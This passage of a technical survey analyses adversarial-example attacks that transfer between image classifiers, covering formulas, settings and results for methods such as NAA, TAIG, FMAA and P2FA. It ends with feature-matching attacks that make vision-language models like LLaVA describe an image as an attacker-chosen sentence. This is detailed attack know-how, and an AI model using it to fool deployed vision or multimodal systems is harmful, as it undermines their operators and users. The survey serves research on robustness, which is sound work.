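Hidden neurons have the same problem. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, describe a neuron y = 2x that feeds an output of min(y, 1). (The paper prints max, but the example only works with min.) At x = 1 the neuron's activation is 2 and the gradient is zero, although the output depends only on this neuron. An attacker who weights neurons by their gradients would ignore it. Lowering its activation by up to 1 would change nothing, but lowering it further would reduce the output.

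### Adding gradients along a path

Integrated gradients, the remedy of Sundararajan and colleagues, adds up gradients on the way from a reference image r to the actual image x. The path is a straight line, x_s = r + s(x − r), with s going from 0 to 1. If F is the network's score for the correct class, the attribution of pixel i is

(xᵢ − rᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x_s)/∂xᵢ ds

A pixel's attribution is the change in the pixel times its average gradient along the path. In the example with f, the input goes from 0 to 2, and the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 1/2 and the change is 2, so the attribution is 1, which is the whole output.

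The pixels' attributions add up to F(x) − F(r), a property called completeness. If the network gives the reference image a score near zero, they add up to nearly all of F(x). Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the reference because it contains no object, though they note that an image of pure noise would also work. In practice, they approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, which they found accurate to within 5%.

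### From pixels to the neurons of one layer

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks*, brought this idea to hidden layers with the Neuron Attribution-based Attack (NAA). They start from completeness, which writes the output as a path integral:

F(x) − F(r) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − rᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ ds

Now choose a layer and write yⱼ for the activation of its neuron j. Pixels can influence the output only through this layer, so the chain rule splits each pixel's gradient into one term per neuron:

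∂F/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (∂F/∂yⱼ)(∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ)

Collecting the terms that pass through neuron j gives that neuron's share of the output:

Aⱼ = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂yⱼ) · [ Σᵢ (xᵢ − rᵢ) ∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ ] ds

Dhamdhere and colleagues had already defined this quantity and named it conductance. The shares of all the neurons in any layer the attacker chooses add up to F(x) − F(r).

The expression in square brackets is the rate at which yⱼ changes as the image moves along the path. Zhang and colleagues considered it too expensive to compute, because it seems to need a separate gradient for every neuron, or nearly a million per path point. They therefore assumed that the two factors in the integral are uncorrelated along the path. The average of a product then equals the product of the averages, and the second average is simply the neuron's total change in activation:

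Aⱼ ≈ (yⱼ(x) − yⱼ(r)) · IAⱼ, where IAⱼ is the average of ∂F/∂yⱼ along the path

Zhang and colleagues call IA the integrated attention. One backward pass per path point supplies it for every neuron in the layer at once.

They justify the assumption by arguing that the first factor depends on the layers after the chosen one and the second on the layers before it. But the attacker evaluates both factors on the same sequence of steadily brighter images, so the factors can easily rise and fall together.

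### What the assumption costs

NAA's approximation is inexact for a network with one input x, one hidden neuron y = x² and the output F = (2/3)y^1.5. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 2/3, and since y is the only neuron in its layer, its true attribution is 2/3. At position s on the path, ∂F/∂y equals s and y changes at a rate of 2s, and the exact integral of s · 2s is 2/3. NAA instead multiplies the average gradient, 1/2, by the change in activation, 1, and gets 1/2. The missing 1/6 is the covariance between the gradient and the rate of change of y, which both grow along the path.

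The approximation can also get the sign wrong. Suppose a neuron's activation rises from 0 to 2 over the first half of the path and falls back to 1 over the second half. The gradient with respect to it is 1 in the first half and 5 in the second, so its true attribution is 1·2 − 5·1 = −3. The approximation multiplies the average gradient, 3, by the net change in activation, 1, and gives +3.

The assumption was not necessary for speed. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, had shown four years earlier that the expression in square brackets needs no gradients at all, because the attacker can read the change in activation off the forward passes:

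Aⱼ ≈ Σₖ ∂F/∂yⱼ(xₖ) · (yⱼ(xₖ) − yⱼ(xₖ₋₁))

The number of backward passes is the same as in NAA. With 30 path points, this sum gives 0.68 in the x² example, compared with 0.52 for NAA's formula.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the assumption helps the attack transfer, since treating the early and late layers as related would tie it to the surrogate. Their only evidence is that NAA transfers successfully from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, and they did not run the attack with exact attributions.

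### The loss and its two signs

A positive attribution means that the neuron supports the correct class, and a negative one means that it counts against it. NAA lets the attacker treat the two groups differently by minimising

Σ f_p(Aⱼ) over neurons with Aⱼ ≥ 0, minus γ · Σ f_n(−Aⱼ) over neurons with Aⱼ < 0

Here Aⱼ is computed for the perturbed image x′, but the integrated attention comes from the clean image and stays fixed. The weight γ (unrelated to the γ in ILPD) sets how much the negative group counts. The functions f_p and f_n can give more weight to large or small attributions. If both functions square their input, for example, a small reduction in an attribution of 4 counts four times as much as the same reduction in an attribution of 1.

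Zhang and colleagues tried logarithms, square roots, squares, exponentials and plain linear functions in combination, and varied γ. The best choice was the simplest, with linear functions for both groups and γ = 1. The two sums then merge into one:

Σⱼ IAⱼ · (yⱼ(x′) − yⱼ(r))

Since yⱼ(r) is constant, it doesn't affect the attack's steps. Without it, the objective is FIA's weighted sum of features, with IA as the weights. The two objectives differ only in that NAA averages gradients over darkened copies of the image, while FIA averages them over copies with randomly masked pixels.

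The attribution itself therefore no longer affects the weights. Suppose one neuron has changed by 4 from its value on the black image and has an average gradient of 0.5, and another has changed by 1 and has an average gradient of 1. Their attributions are 2 and 1, but NAA puts twice as much weight on the second neuron. The non-linear functions would have let the size of the attribution influence the weights, but they made the attack worse.

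### NAA's results

The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, a budget of 16/255 and ten steps of MI-FGSM. Each of four networks served in turn as the surrogate, and the victims were the other three plus five adversarially trained models. The table gives average success rates (%), excluding the surrogate.

| Surrogate | MI-FGSM, ordinary | FIA, ordinary | NAA, ordinary | MI-FGSM, adv. trained | FIA, adv. trained | NAA, adv. trained |
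|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 37.9 | 78.0 | 81.5 | 16.6 | 39.4 | 51.4 |
| Inception-v4 | 47.4 | 78.2 | 80.8 | 18.2 | 37.4 | 47.8 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 50.9 | 76.6 | 78.3 | 22.9 | 51.9 | 59.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 49.0 | 81.0 | 84.8 | 22.7 | 47.9 | 60.7 |

NAA beats FIA by only 2.9 points on average against ordinary victim models, far less than FIA's lead over MI-FGSM. The gain is 10.6 points against adversarially trained models. Zhang and colleagues also combined each attack with two input transformations and tested adversarial images made on Inception-v3 against seven other defences. Success rates averaged 57.9% for NAA, 52.0% for FIA and 40.1% for MI-FGSM.

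More path points made NAA stronger, but Zhang and colleagues used 30 to limit the computation. FIA's standard settings also use 30 masked copies, so NAA's lead over FIA probably doesn't come from averaging more gradients.

They did not test the choice of reference image. They state that a black image works well in practice, but their only support is that it suits attribution, which aims to explain a score. An attack needs weights that carry over to other networks, and a grey or blurred reference might produce weights that carry over better or worse.

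It is also unclear how closely the tested attack follows the derivation. Zhang and colleagues say they implemented the integrated attention following SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. If their path images also contained noise, some of the gain may come from the noise.

### Replacing the straight path

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *DANAA*, kept NAA's formula, including the assumption of zero covariance, but changed the path. Instead of brightening a black image, their Double Adversarial Neuron Attribution Attack (DANAA) starts from the clean image and moves it a little at a time:

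xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + η · sign(∇F(xₜ)) + Gaussian noise )

The weights are the sums of the gradients ∂F/∂yⱼ at the images along this path. Jin and colleagues reason that a path following the attack should show which neurons matter to it.

Changing the path also changes what the attributions add up to. Completeness means that the attributions along any smooth path sum to the output at the end minus the output at the start. For a path that starts from a black image, this difference is nearly the whole score. DANAA's path runs between the clean image and a perturbed one, so its attributions sum only to the change in output between those two images, although Jin and colleagues treat the total as the score itself.

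The DANAA paper repeated NAA's comparison with the same four surrogates, also at 16/255. On average, DANAA fooled ordinary victims 83.2% of the time, compared with 79.2% for NAA and 73.2% for FIA. On adversarially trained victims, the paper reports an average gain over NAA of 7.1 points, with a maximum of 9.0. DANAA also did better than FIA in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, fooling Inception-v3 69.9% of the time from a ResNet-50 surrogate, compared with 40.2% for FIA.

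In this comparison, NAA leads FIA by 6.0 points on ordinary victim models, about twice the lead Zhang and colleagues found, and by 7.3 points on adversarially trained ones, about two thirds of the lead they found. FIA's mask probability may partly explain the discrepancy, since its best value differs between the two groups.

DANAA's settings make it doubtful that the adversarial direction accounts for most of its gain. The step size η is 0.0025 and the standard deviation of the noise is 0.25, so before clipping, the random part of each step is typically about a hundred times as large as the adversarial part. The images along the path are mostly noisy versions of the clean photograph, with a slight drift towards misclassification. The drift seems to matter somewhat, since an η of 0.0025 worked better on most victim models than one ten times smaller. But Jin and colleagues varied the noise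 only between 0.2 and 0.4, and did not try the path without noise or the noise without the gradient step, so their experiments don't show how much each contributes.

### Integrated gradients on pixels

The Transferable Attack based on Integrated Gradients (TAIG) has no hidden-layer objective. Huang and Kong (2022), in *Transferable Adversarial Attack based on Integrated Gradients*, compute the integrated gradients of the correct class's logit for every pixel and use their sign where I-FGSM would use the sign of an ordinary gradient:

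x ← x − α · sign(IG(x))

TAIG recomputes the attributions at every step, whereas NAA calculates its weights once. TAIG needs 30 gradients per step, so a run of 100 steps takes 3,000.

TAIG has two versions. TAIG-S uses the straight path from a black image. Huang and Kong point out that no pixel can be darker than black, so the factor (xᵢ − rᵢ) is never negative and doesn't affect the sign. TAIG-S therefore amounts to following the average gradient over darkened copies of the image, much as NAA's objective reduces to an average gradient at a hidden layer. TAIG-R adds random noise to the points on the straight line, which makes the path jagged.

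With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 8/255, TAIG-S fooled five other convolutional networks 33.3% of the time on average, and TAIG-R fooled them 53.7% of the time. LinBP, with the same number of gradients, reached 45.4%. At 16/255, the averages were 63.8% for TAIG-S, 88.2% for TAIG-R and 85.1% for LinBP.

TAIG can also supply the guide for ILA, which does act on a hidden layer. At 8/255, ILA with a TAIG-S guide reached 50.2%, a gain of 17 points over TAIG-S alone. With a TAIG-R guide it reached 55.7%, a gain of only 2 points over TAIG-R alone. As with ILA++, the hidden-layer stage adds much less when the first attack already varies the image.

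### Is it the attribution that transfers?

Zhang and colleagues say NAA succeeds because it estimates each neuron's importance more accurately. Comparing TAIG's two versions is one way to check this kind of explanation. Both satisfy completeness and use 30 gradients per step, yet they differ by 20 points at 8/255. The difference could come from the noise in TAIG-R's path, but not from accounting for the full output, which both versions do.

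A more precise integral doesn't seem to help either. Huang and Kong raised the number of points on TAIG-S's path from 20 to 70, but the average success rate stayed between 33.3% and 33.9%. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Integrated Gradient-based Transferable Adversarial Examples by Refining the Integration Path*, found a likely reason. Neighbouring points on a straight path differ only in brightness and have almost the same gradients, so adding more points provides little new information.

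Ren and colleagues then found that, for a fixed number of gradients, varying the image helped more than using a finer path. Their attack, MuMoDIG, also works on pixels, and they allowed it six gradients per step with a ResNet-18 surrogate. When it computed all six at points along one path, its success rate was 84.7% on three convolutional victims and 53.3% on four transformers. When it computed them on six randomly resized, padded, shifted or otherwise transformed copies of the image, the rates were 90.0% and 62.3%.

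They also found that a reference image that is valid for attribution can make an attack much less effective. An earlier pixel attack with a black reference had an average success rate of 50.8%, which fell to 13.6% when they replaced the black image with several arbitrary references. Attribution needs the factor (xᵢ − rᵢ) to measure a pixel's contribution, but wherever the reference is brighter than the image, the factor is negative and reverses the sign of the attack's step, pushing the pixel the wrong way. NAA avoids this failure because the corresponding factor drops out of its steps.

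The average gradient that NAA ends up using is a poor measure of importance by the standards of the attribution literature. Dhamdhere and colleagues tested it under the name "internal influence" by removing filters from an Inception network in order of importance, one image at a time. Removing ten or fewer filters with the highest conductance changed the prediction on 97 of 100 images, while removing the ten with the highest internal influence changed it on only 5. This counts against the explanation that NAA transfers because its attribution is accurate. It need not make NAA a worse attack, because a linear objective should weight each neuron by how the output responds to it, rather than by how much the neuron has contributed.

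Averaging over darkened images may still be worthwhile because it credits neurons that are saturated at the clean image. FIA's masked copies could do some of this too, since they also differ from the clean image, so Zhang and colleagues' objection that FIA relies on a saturated gradient is only partly fair. NAA's advantage over simpler methods is also modest. It did no better than DI²-FGSM in Li and colleagues' ILPD experiments. In Ren and colleagues' tests on four vision transformers, NAA averaged 39.5% and MuMoDIG averaged 62.3%.

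An experiment could settle the matter by keeping the layer, the 30 images and the optimiser fixed and changing only the neuron weights. One run would use NAA's average gradients. The other would use each neuron's exact attribution, computed with the formula of Shrikumar and colleagues, divided by the neuron's change in activation. This ratio is also an average gradient, but it gives more weight to the parts of the path where the neuron's activation changes most. If the attack transferred better with the exact version, the accuracy of the attribution would matter. In a small test on handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues found that exact attributions predicted the effect of switching off neurons no better than a single gradient times the change in activation, though they warn against generalising from this result.

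## Updating the weights while the attack runs

FIA and NAA calculate their weights from altered copies of the clean image, then use the same weights for all ten steps of the attack. The weights estimate how the correct class's logit responds to each hidden feature, and that response can change once the features have moved. Suppose the logit depends on two features, a and b:

logit = 2 · max(a − 3, 0) + b

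At the clean features (4.5, 4), the logit is 7 and its gradient is (2, 1), so a gets twice as much weight as b. Once a falls below 3, lowering it further has no effect on the logit, and the correct weights are (0, 1). If the weights are fixed, lowering a still improves the attack's objective twice as much as lowering b.

Recomputing the weights at every step keeps them up to date, but it can cancel the benefit of attacking a hidden layer. If the attacker uses a single gradient at the current image as the weights, the chain rule makes each step identical to a step of an ordinary attack on the correct logit. The weights then reflect the surrogate's errors, which Li and colleagues found make its gradients diverge from the victim's. The attacker therefore has to decide how closely the weights should follow the changing image.

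### Carrying weights over between steps

He, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the Transferability via Feature-Momentum Adversarial Attack*, keep a running total of weights. At each step, their Feature-Momentum Adversarial Attack (FMAA) averages gradients over 30 masked copies of the current image, as FIA does for the clean one. It scales this average ḡ so that its absolute values add up to 1, then updates the total:

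βₜ₊₁ = λ · βₜ + ḡₜ / ‖ḡₜ‖₁

The attack uses β as its importance weights and takes one MI-FGSM step to lower Σᵢ βᵢhᵢ(x′). The paper defines ḡ as a gradient of the training loss, but under that definition the step would reduce the loss and help the correct class. The formula works if ḡ is the gradient of the correct class's logit, as in FIA.

Because λ is 1.1, older gradients count more with each step, whereas momentum usually makes them fade. By the tenth step, the first gradient counts about 2.4 times as much as the newest, and the first five make up 62% of the total. The weights therefore change during the attack but still come mostly from images near its start.

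The table shows average success rates (%) at 16/255, excluding the surrogate. Each surrogate has eight ordinary victims and five adversarially trained ones.

| Surrogate | FIA, ordinary | FMAA, ordinary | FIA, adv. trained | FMAA, adv. trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 74.5 | 84.5 | 46.6 | 53.3 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 74.1 | 84.3 | 48.0 | 66.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 88.3 | 93.0 | 75.0 | 79.4 |
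| VGG-16 | 95.5 | 97.4 | 90.6 | 92.8 |

FMAA beats FIA in every row, with the largest gains on the two Inception surrogates, where FIA had the most room to improve. On Inception-v3, part of the gain may come from attacking an earlier layer than FIA normally does. The choice of layer can't explain the equally large gain on Inception-ResNet-v2, where FMAA attacks FIA's usual layer.

He and colleagues also combined four surrogates, two VGGs and two ResNets, to attack the adversarially trained victims. FMAA averaged 95.9%, compared with 92.3% for DIM and 89.3% for FIA, so with several surrogates, DIM's random image transformations were more useful than FIA's fixed feature weights.

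The most informative ablation varied λ from 0 to 4 with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. At λ = 0, the weights come only from the current image. At very large λ, the first gradient dominates, so the weights are nearly fixed, as in FIA. On the four victims that He and colleagues tested, two of them adversarially trained, the success rate was highest with λ between 1.0 and 1.5, so a mixture worked better than either fully refreshed or nearly fixed weights.

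This fits the idea that weights can go stale, but momentum may also help by making the weights less noisy. With momentum, the weights at the tenth step draw on 300 masked copies, compared with 30 when λ is 0. FIA gained little from using more than 30 copies, although its tests stopped at 40 and all the copies came from the same clean image. Running FIA with 300 copies would show how much of FMAA's lead comes from averaging.

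FMAA also changes how much of the image it hides, masking 40% of the pixels at the first step and 10% afterwards. In tests by He and colleagues, heavy masking followed by light masking worked well, and they suggest that the first step's masking still influences later steps. Since λ is above 1, the first gradient does keep the largest share of the total.

### Weights from an ordinary attack's path

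*Improving the transferability of adversarial examples through black-box feature attacks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces BFA, which instead computes its weights on the intermediate images of an I-FGSM run. This is meant to suppress "white-box" features, which matter mainly to the surrogate, and strengthen "black-box" features, which an unseen network is likely to use too.

Intermediate images could help separate the two. I-FGSM probably disrupts the surrogate's most fragile features early, so a gradient computed on a partly attacked image may give more weight to the features that still support the correct class. But later gradients could also be worse, as ILA's guides were when I-FGSM ran for too long.

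BFA also changes FIA's loss to treat features that support the correct class separately from those that count against it. NAA allowed for this too, but got its best results by treating the two groups equally. In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues found that BFA scored highest among the attacks that change the objective, and they attributed its success to this separation. However, the benchmark compares complete attacks, so it can't show whether the separation or the intermediate images explain BFA's score.

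BFA did much worse in the supplement to *SMP-Attack*. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it averaged 66.3% on ten other convolutional networks, compared with 78.1% for FIA. With Inception-v3, BFA led by 68.1% to 58.7%. The disagreement with the benchmark is clearest for images made on ResNet-50 and tested on VGG-16. The supplement gives 90.4% for FIA and 81.7% for BFA, while the benchmark gives 71.2% for FIA and 94.1% for BFA. Differences in the networks' weights, the chosen layer or the code could explain this. Until someone finds the cause, BFA's lead over FIA is hard to trust as a general result.

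### Moving the features before the pixels

Liu and colleagues claim that earlier feature-level attacks essentially move the features once in the direction of the importance weights, however many times they change the pixels. Their Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA) follows from this claim.

For fixed weights, the claim is easy to prove in feature space. With z for the features and w for the weights, the gradient of w · z is always w, so K steps of size η give

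z_K = z₀ − Kηw

One step of size Kη gives the same result. Similarly, the gradient of NRDM's distance objective points along the current feature discrepancy, so following it in feature space lengthens that discrepancy without changing its direction.

The claim is harder to extend to the real attack, which moves pixels. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels at the current image. A sign step of size α changes the features by approximately

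−α · J · sign(Jᵀw)

The dot product of this change with w is −α‖Jᵀw‖₁, so the weighted sum falls as intended. But the change need not point along −w. Suppose a one-unit increase in the first pixel raises feature 1 by 2, and a one-unit increase in the second raises feature 2 by 1. With w = (1, 1), a step moves the features in the direction (−2, −1), because the same pixel change moves feature 1 twice as far as feature 2.

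Several pixel steps don't add up to one larger step either, because the extractor h is non-linear, so J changes with the image, and because clipping stops some pixels before others. The equivalence is therefore exact for steps taken directly in feature space but approximate for an attack on pixels.

The quality of the approximation depends on the weights. ILA also has a fixed linear objective, and in Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test its final discrepancy had a cosine of about 0.90 with the guide, which is fairly close to a move in a single direction. ILA's guide is a change that an image within the budget can produce. FIA's weights may not match any such change, so its discrepancy could be much less aligned with them.

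Liu and colleagues' argument also doesn't apply to every earlier attack, since FMAA changes its weights at each step and ILPD recomputes the gradient through g as the image changes. It applies to attacks with fixed weights, whose objective rewards the same direction at every step, however the features have already changed. The same limitation motivated FMAA.

P2FA's answer is to take the steps in feature space, in three stages:

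1. Pass the image through the surrogate as far as the chosen layer to get its features z₀.
2. Move the features several times under the guidance of their importance, z_{k+1} = z_k − ηw(z_k).
3. Search for an image within the pixel budget whose features match the final z_K.

Repeating the second stage helps only if the attacker recomputes the weights w after each move. With fixed weights, the K moves would be equivalent to a single move, by Liu and colleagues' argument.

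In the two-feature example, two moves along the fixed weights (2, 1) take the features from (4.5, 4) to (0.5, 2). If the attacker recomputes the weights after the first move, they become (0, 1), and the features end at (2.5, 2). The logit is 2 in both cases, so the extra 2 units by which the fixed weights lowered a had no effect on it. On a real network, that extra change would use up part of the pixel budget, which the attacker could instead use to lower b further.

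The third stage resembles the feature matching of Sabour and colleagues, except that their target features came from a real photograph, while P2FA's target may not correspond to any image. Conv3.3 of VGG-16 has about 800,000 activations, but the input has only about 150,000 pixel values, so most combinations of activations are impossible even without a pixel budget. The attacker therefore has to settle for a near match, and the result depends heavily on how the search measures nearness. Plain squared distance, for instance, counts an error in an unimportant feature as much as an equal error in an important one.

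Moving the features repeatedly also makes the target depend more on g, the part of the surrogate that feature-level attacks were meant to rely on less. Each new w describes how the surrogate's classifier responds to features farther from the clean ones, and perhaps from those of any real image. A victim may respond differently to these features.

Liu and colleagues report that P2FA transfers better than earlier attacks. In the 2026 benchmark, it came second to BFA among the methods that change the objective. These results show that the full attack works well, but they don't confirm the theory behind it. A direct test would compare one feature move with several while keeping the total distance moved, the averaging and the image search the same.

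### Weights at more than one layer

An attacker can also change the weights by switching to another layer during the attack. SMP-Attack targets a shallow layer in its first step and a middle layer in the other nine. On VGG-16, these are the first convolutional layer and conv3.3. The reasoning is that shallow layers contain generic patterns that many networks use, while middle layers contain features of the object.

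SMP-Attack makes its irregular patches by grouping pixels according to a distance that combines position and colour. It assigns each pixel to the nearest patch centre, moves each centre to the average of its pixels, and repeats this a few times. One setting controls the size of the patches. Another, c, sets the balance between colour and position. A high c gives nearly square patches, while a low c gives patches that follow the edges of objects. The attack averages gradients over copies with several values of both settings, using nearly square patches for the shallow layer and more irregular ones for the middle layer.

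The supplement to *SMP-Attack* proves that the method becomes RPA when c is infinite and both stages use the same layer, and becomes FIA when each patch is also a single pixel. It then cites this to explain SMP-Attack's better results. But the proof shows only that the best possible settings can do no worse than FIA or RPA. It doesn't show how well the settings the researchers chose perform.

Their ablations are better evidence. With VGG-16 and Inception-ResNet-v2 as surrogates, varying both the size and the shape of the patches worked better than varying either alone. Adding the shallow first step to FIA, RPA and NAA improved all three, so the staging helps even without the irregular patches. Running the stages in sequence also worked better than optimising both layers at once or alternating between them. One shallow step was better than two, and replacing it with one or two final steps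 on a deep layer was worse, which the researchers attribute to overfitting.

According to Wang and colleagues, the Multi-Feature Attention Attack (MFAA) of Zheng, Ke and colleagues gathers gradients recursively from deeper layers to shallower ones and combines them into guidance maps, which it then disrupts step by step. MFAA keeps information from several depths, while FIA uses only the gradient that reaches its chosen layer after passing back through the deeper ones.

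The supplement to *SMP-Attack* reports tests of both methods. The table gives average success rates (%) on convolutional networks other than the surrogate, about half of them adversarially trained.

| Surrogate | FIA | RPA | MFAA | SMP-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.1 | 83.9 | 79.6 | 86.8 |
| VGG-19 | 92.3 | 93.0 | 95.4 | 95.7 |
| Inception-v3 | 58.7 | 62.1 | 66.4 | 68.2 |

MFAA beats FIA with all three surrogates but loses to RPA on ResNet-50, where better masking helped more than gradients from several layers. On VGG-19, MFAA and SMP-Attack perform almost equally, although they combine layers in opposite orders. The table doesn't show which order is better, because SMP-Attack also has better masks.

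Wu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *A Multi-Layer Feature Importance Attack Method Based on Iterative Accumulated Gradients*, combine several layers with gradients accumulated over the attack's steps. They report about the same success rate as the best competing method on undefended models, with less computation, and a success rate 2.6 percentage points higher on defended models.

### The cost in gradients

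Most of these attacks take ten steps, but they compute very different numbers of gradients for each image:

| Attack | Gradients for the weights | Gradients for the steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| FIA or NAA | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| RPA | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| FMAA | 300 | 10 | 310 |

FMAA therefore needs nearly eight times as many gradients as FIA. The ratio of running times should be roughly similar, though the gradients for the weights run back only to the hidden layer and those for the steps run from there to the pixels. The λ ablation is fair in its use of computation because every setting uses 310 gradients, but the comparison with FIA gives FMAA an advantage. A benchmark that gives every attack ten steps without limiting the gradients per step is unfair in the same way. One round of P2FA uses KN + M gradients, where K is the number of feature moves, N is the number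 of gradients averaged for each move and M is the number of steps taken to find the matching image.

Staging also takes more computation, because the attacker needs weights for two layers. For FIA with 30 copies at each layer, the total would rise from 40 gradients to 70. The measured times fit this estimate: they rose from 2.74 to 4.97 seconds per image for FIA and from 6.11 to 10.89 for RPA. The time for SMP-Attack rose from 5.15 to 11.25 seconds, although the supplement says that staging adds no significant overhead.

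The supplement also reports efficiency as the number of steps before the victim first misclassifies the image. For images made on ResNet-152 and tested on VGG-16, the average was 4.74 steps for SMP-Attack, 4.79 for MFAA and 5.57 for FIA. SMP-Attack saved less than one step compared with FIA, a small gain given that it takes four times as long per image.

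## Steering a victim towards a chosen class

A targeted attack has to raise the target class's logit above those of all other classes, of which ImageNet has 999, so lowering the correct class's logit may not be enough. Suppose the victim's logits are 10 for the correct class, 8 for a similar class and 4 for the target. A perturbation that lowers the first by 5 and raises the last by 3 changes the logits to 5, 8 and 7, so the victim predicts the similar class instead of the target.

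Targeted transfer therefore requires the two networks to assign the altered image to the same wrong class, as well as to have similar boundaries around the correct class. *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues, 2019) states that its attack assumes the direction from the clean image's features to the target class is similar in both networks. Earlier results had already given reasons to doubt this assumption. The networks that Liu and colleagues studied disagreed on wrong labels, and the images that Sabour and colleagues matched to a guide photograph seldom transferred to the guide's class.

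### Matching a target image

The Activation Attack of Inkawhich and colleagues matches an image's features to those of a guide photograph, much as Sabour and colleagues did, and takes the guide from the target class. It runs for ten steps with momentum and does not use the classification loss. The attacker keeps a small library of photographs from each class and chooses the target-class photograph whose features are farthest from the clean image's.

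On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 0.07 (about 18/255), adversarial images made on DenseNet-121 raised ResNet-50's error rate to 91.4%, about what random guessing among ten classes would give. ResNet-50 classified them as the chosen class 32.6 percentage points more often than it did images made with targeted MI-FGSM.

The advantage disappeared on ImageNet, which has a hundred times as many classes. Gao, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment*, ran the Activation Attack and MI-FGSM between all 12 ordered pairs of four networks, with random target classes and the same budget. The Activation Attack did worse than MI-FGSM on every pair, and its success rate never reached 2%.

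Gao and colleagues blame Euclidean distance, which compares two feature maps position by position. Suppose a channel with four positions responds to dogs, and the target photograph, which has a dog on the right, gives (0, 0, 0, 5). A perturbed image that triggers the channel on the left gives (5, 0, 0, 0), which is 7.1 away from the target. An image that doesn't trigger the channel at all gives (0, 0, 0, 0), which is only 5 away. An attacker minimising this distance would therefore choose the second image, even though only the first has the dog feature. Taking the farthest photograph as the target makes this worse, because it tends to select photographs with a very different layout.

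Their two replacements ignore position. The Global-wise Alignment Attack matches the mean and variance of each channel, which are the same whether the dog is on the left or the right. The Pair-wise Alignment Attack treats the features at each position as a vector with one entry per channel. It then compares the perturbed image's vectors sᵢ with the target's vectors tⱼ by minimising

average of k(sᵢ, sⱼ) + average of k(tᵢ, tⱼ) − 2 · average of k(sᵢ, tⱼ)

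where the function k, called a kernel, measures how similar two vectors are. This quantity is the squared maximum mean discrepancy, which statisticians use to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. Gao and colleagues got their best results with k(s, t) = (s · t)². Multiplied out, the objective then compares the average product of activations for every pair of channels. The attack copies which patterns occur together in the target photograph, wherever in the picture they are.

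The table gives targeted success rates in per cent, with the squared kernel for the pair-wise attack.

| Attack | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 to DenseNet-121 | Average of 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 2.44 | 3.96 | 1.16 | 1.26 |
| Activation Attack | 1.78 | 1.96 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Global-wise Alignment | 4.22 | 3.92 | 0.72 | 1.52 |
| Pair-wise Alignment | 6.08 | 7.36 | 1.00 | 2.41 |

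The pair-wise attack beats MI-FGSM on nine surrogate-victim pairs but loses on all three that use VGG-19 as the surrogate. Gao and colleagues report a largest lead of 6.92 points over earlier attacks, measured against the weakest of three baselines. The lead over MI-FGSM is 3.64 points.

Part of their theoretical argument doesn't apply to their best attack, which uses the squared dot product as its kernel. They argue that the discrepancy is zero only when the two distributions are identical, but that is true of a Gaussian kernel and not of the squared dot product. They also tried a Gaussian kernel, and it had the lowest average of the three kernels, so reproducing everything about one photograph's features apparently gives no advantage.

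The choice of target class matters more than any of these refinements. The pair-wise attack, transferred from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, succeeded 38.0% of the time when the target was the second most likely class for the clean image, 11.2% when it was the 100th most likely and 1.7% when it was the least likely. Making a classifier label a cat as a dog is much easier than making it label a cat as an aeroplane, so targeted results from different papers are comparable only if the researchers chose their targets in the same way.

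### Matching a target in image–text encoders

Feature matching has since become a common way to attack vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Many of these models process the picture with a CLIP-type encoder. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that learn to give a picture and its caption similar feature vectors. The target is now a sentence, and the attack succeeds if the victim's description of the picture matches it. Earlier attacks, such as MF-it and MF-ii, work on the encoder's final output. MF-it moves this output towards the encoding of the target sentence, and MF-ii moves it towards the encoding of a picture that illustrates the sentence.

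Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SGHA-Attack*, keep the match with the sentence and add three terms to the loss:

1. A text-to-image model generates pictures of the target sentence, and the attacker keeps the five that the surrogate rates closest to it. The first term moves the final output towards the encodings of these five pictures.
2. The second term does the same at intermediate layers, such as 7, 9 and 11 of a 12-layer encoder. It matches a global vector that the encoder carries alongside the patches, and also the mean of the patch vectors.
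3. The third term moves the global vector at those layers towards the text encoder's features at a corresponding depth, after passing both through CLIP's final projections.

Averaging over patches discards their positions, much as Gao and colleagues' statistics do. The attack also weights the five pictures by their similarity to the sentence, but at the chosen setting the target is close to a plain average. By the printed formula, two pictures whose cosine similarities differ by 0.1 get weights only 2% apart.

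The table gives success rates in per cent for three open models, and the ablation shows what the intermediate layers add. The perturbation budget was 8/255, and GPT-4 judged whether each victim's answer matched the target sentence.

| Loss | UniDiffuser | BLIP-2 | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence only, final output | 48.2 | 70.6 | 27.6 |
| Plus pictures, final output | 83.2 | 83.3 | 66.1 |
| Plus pictures, intermediate layers | 84.9 | 92.3 | 92.9 |
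| All terms | 89.4 | 94.7 | 96.4 |

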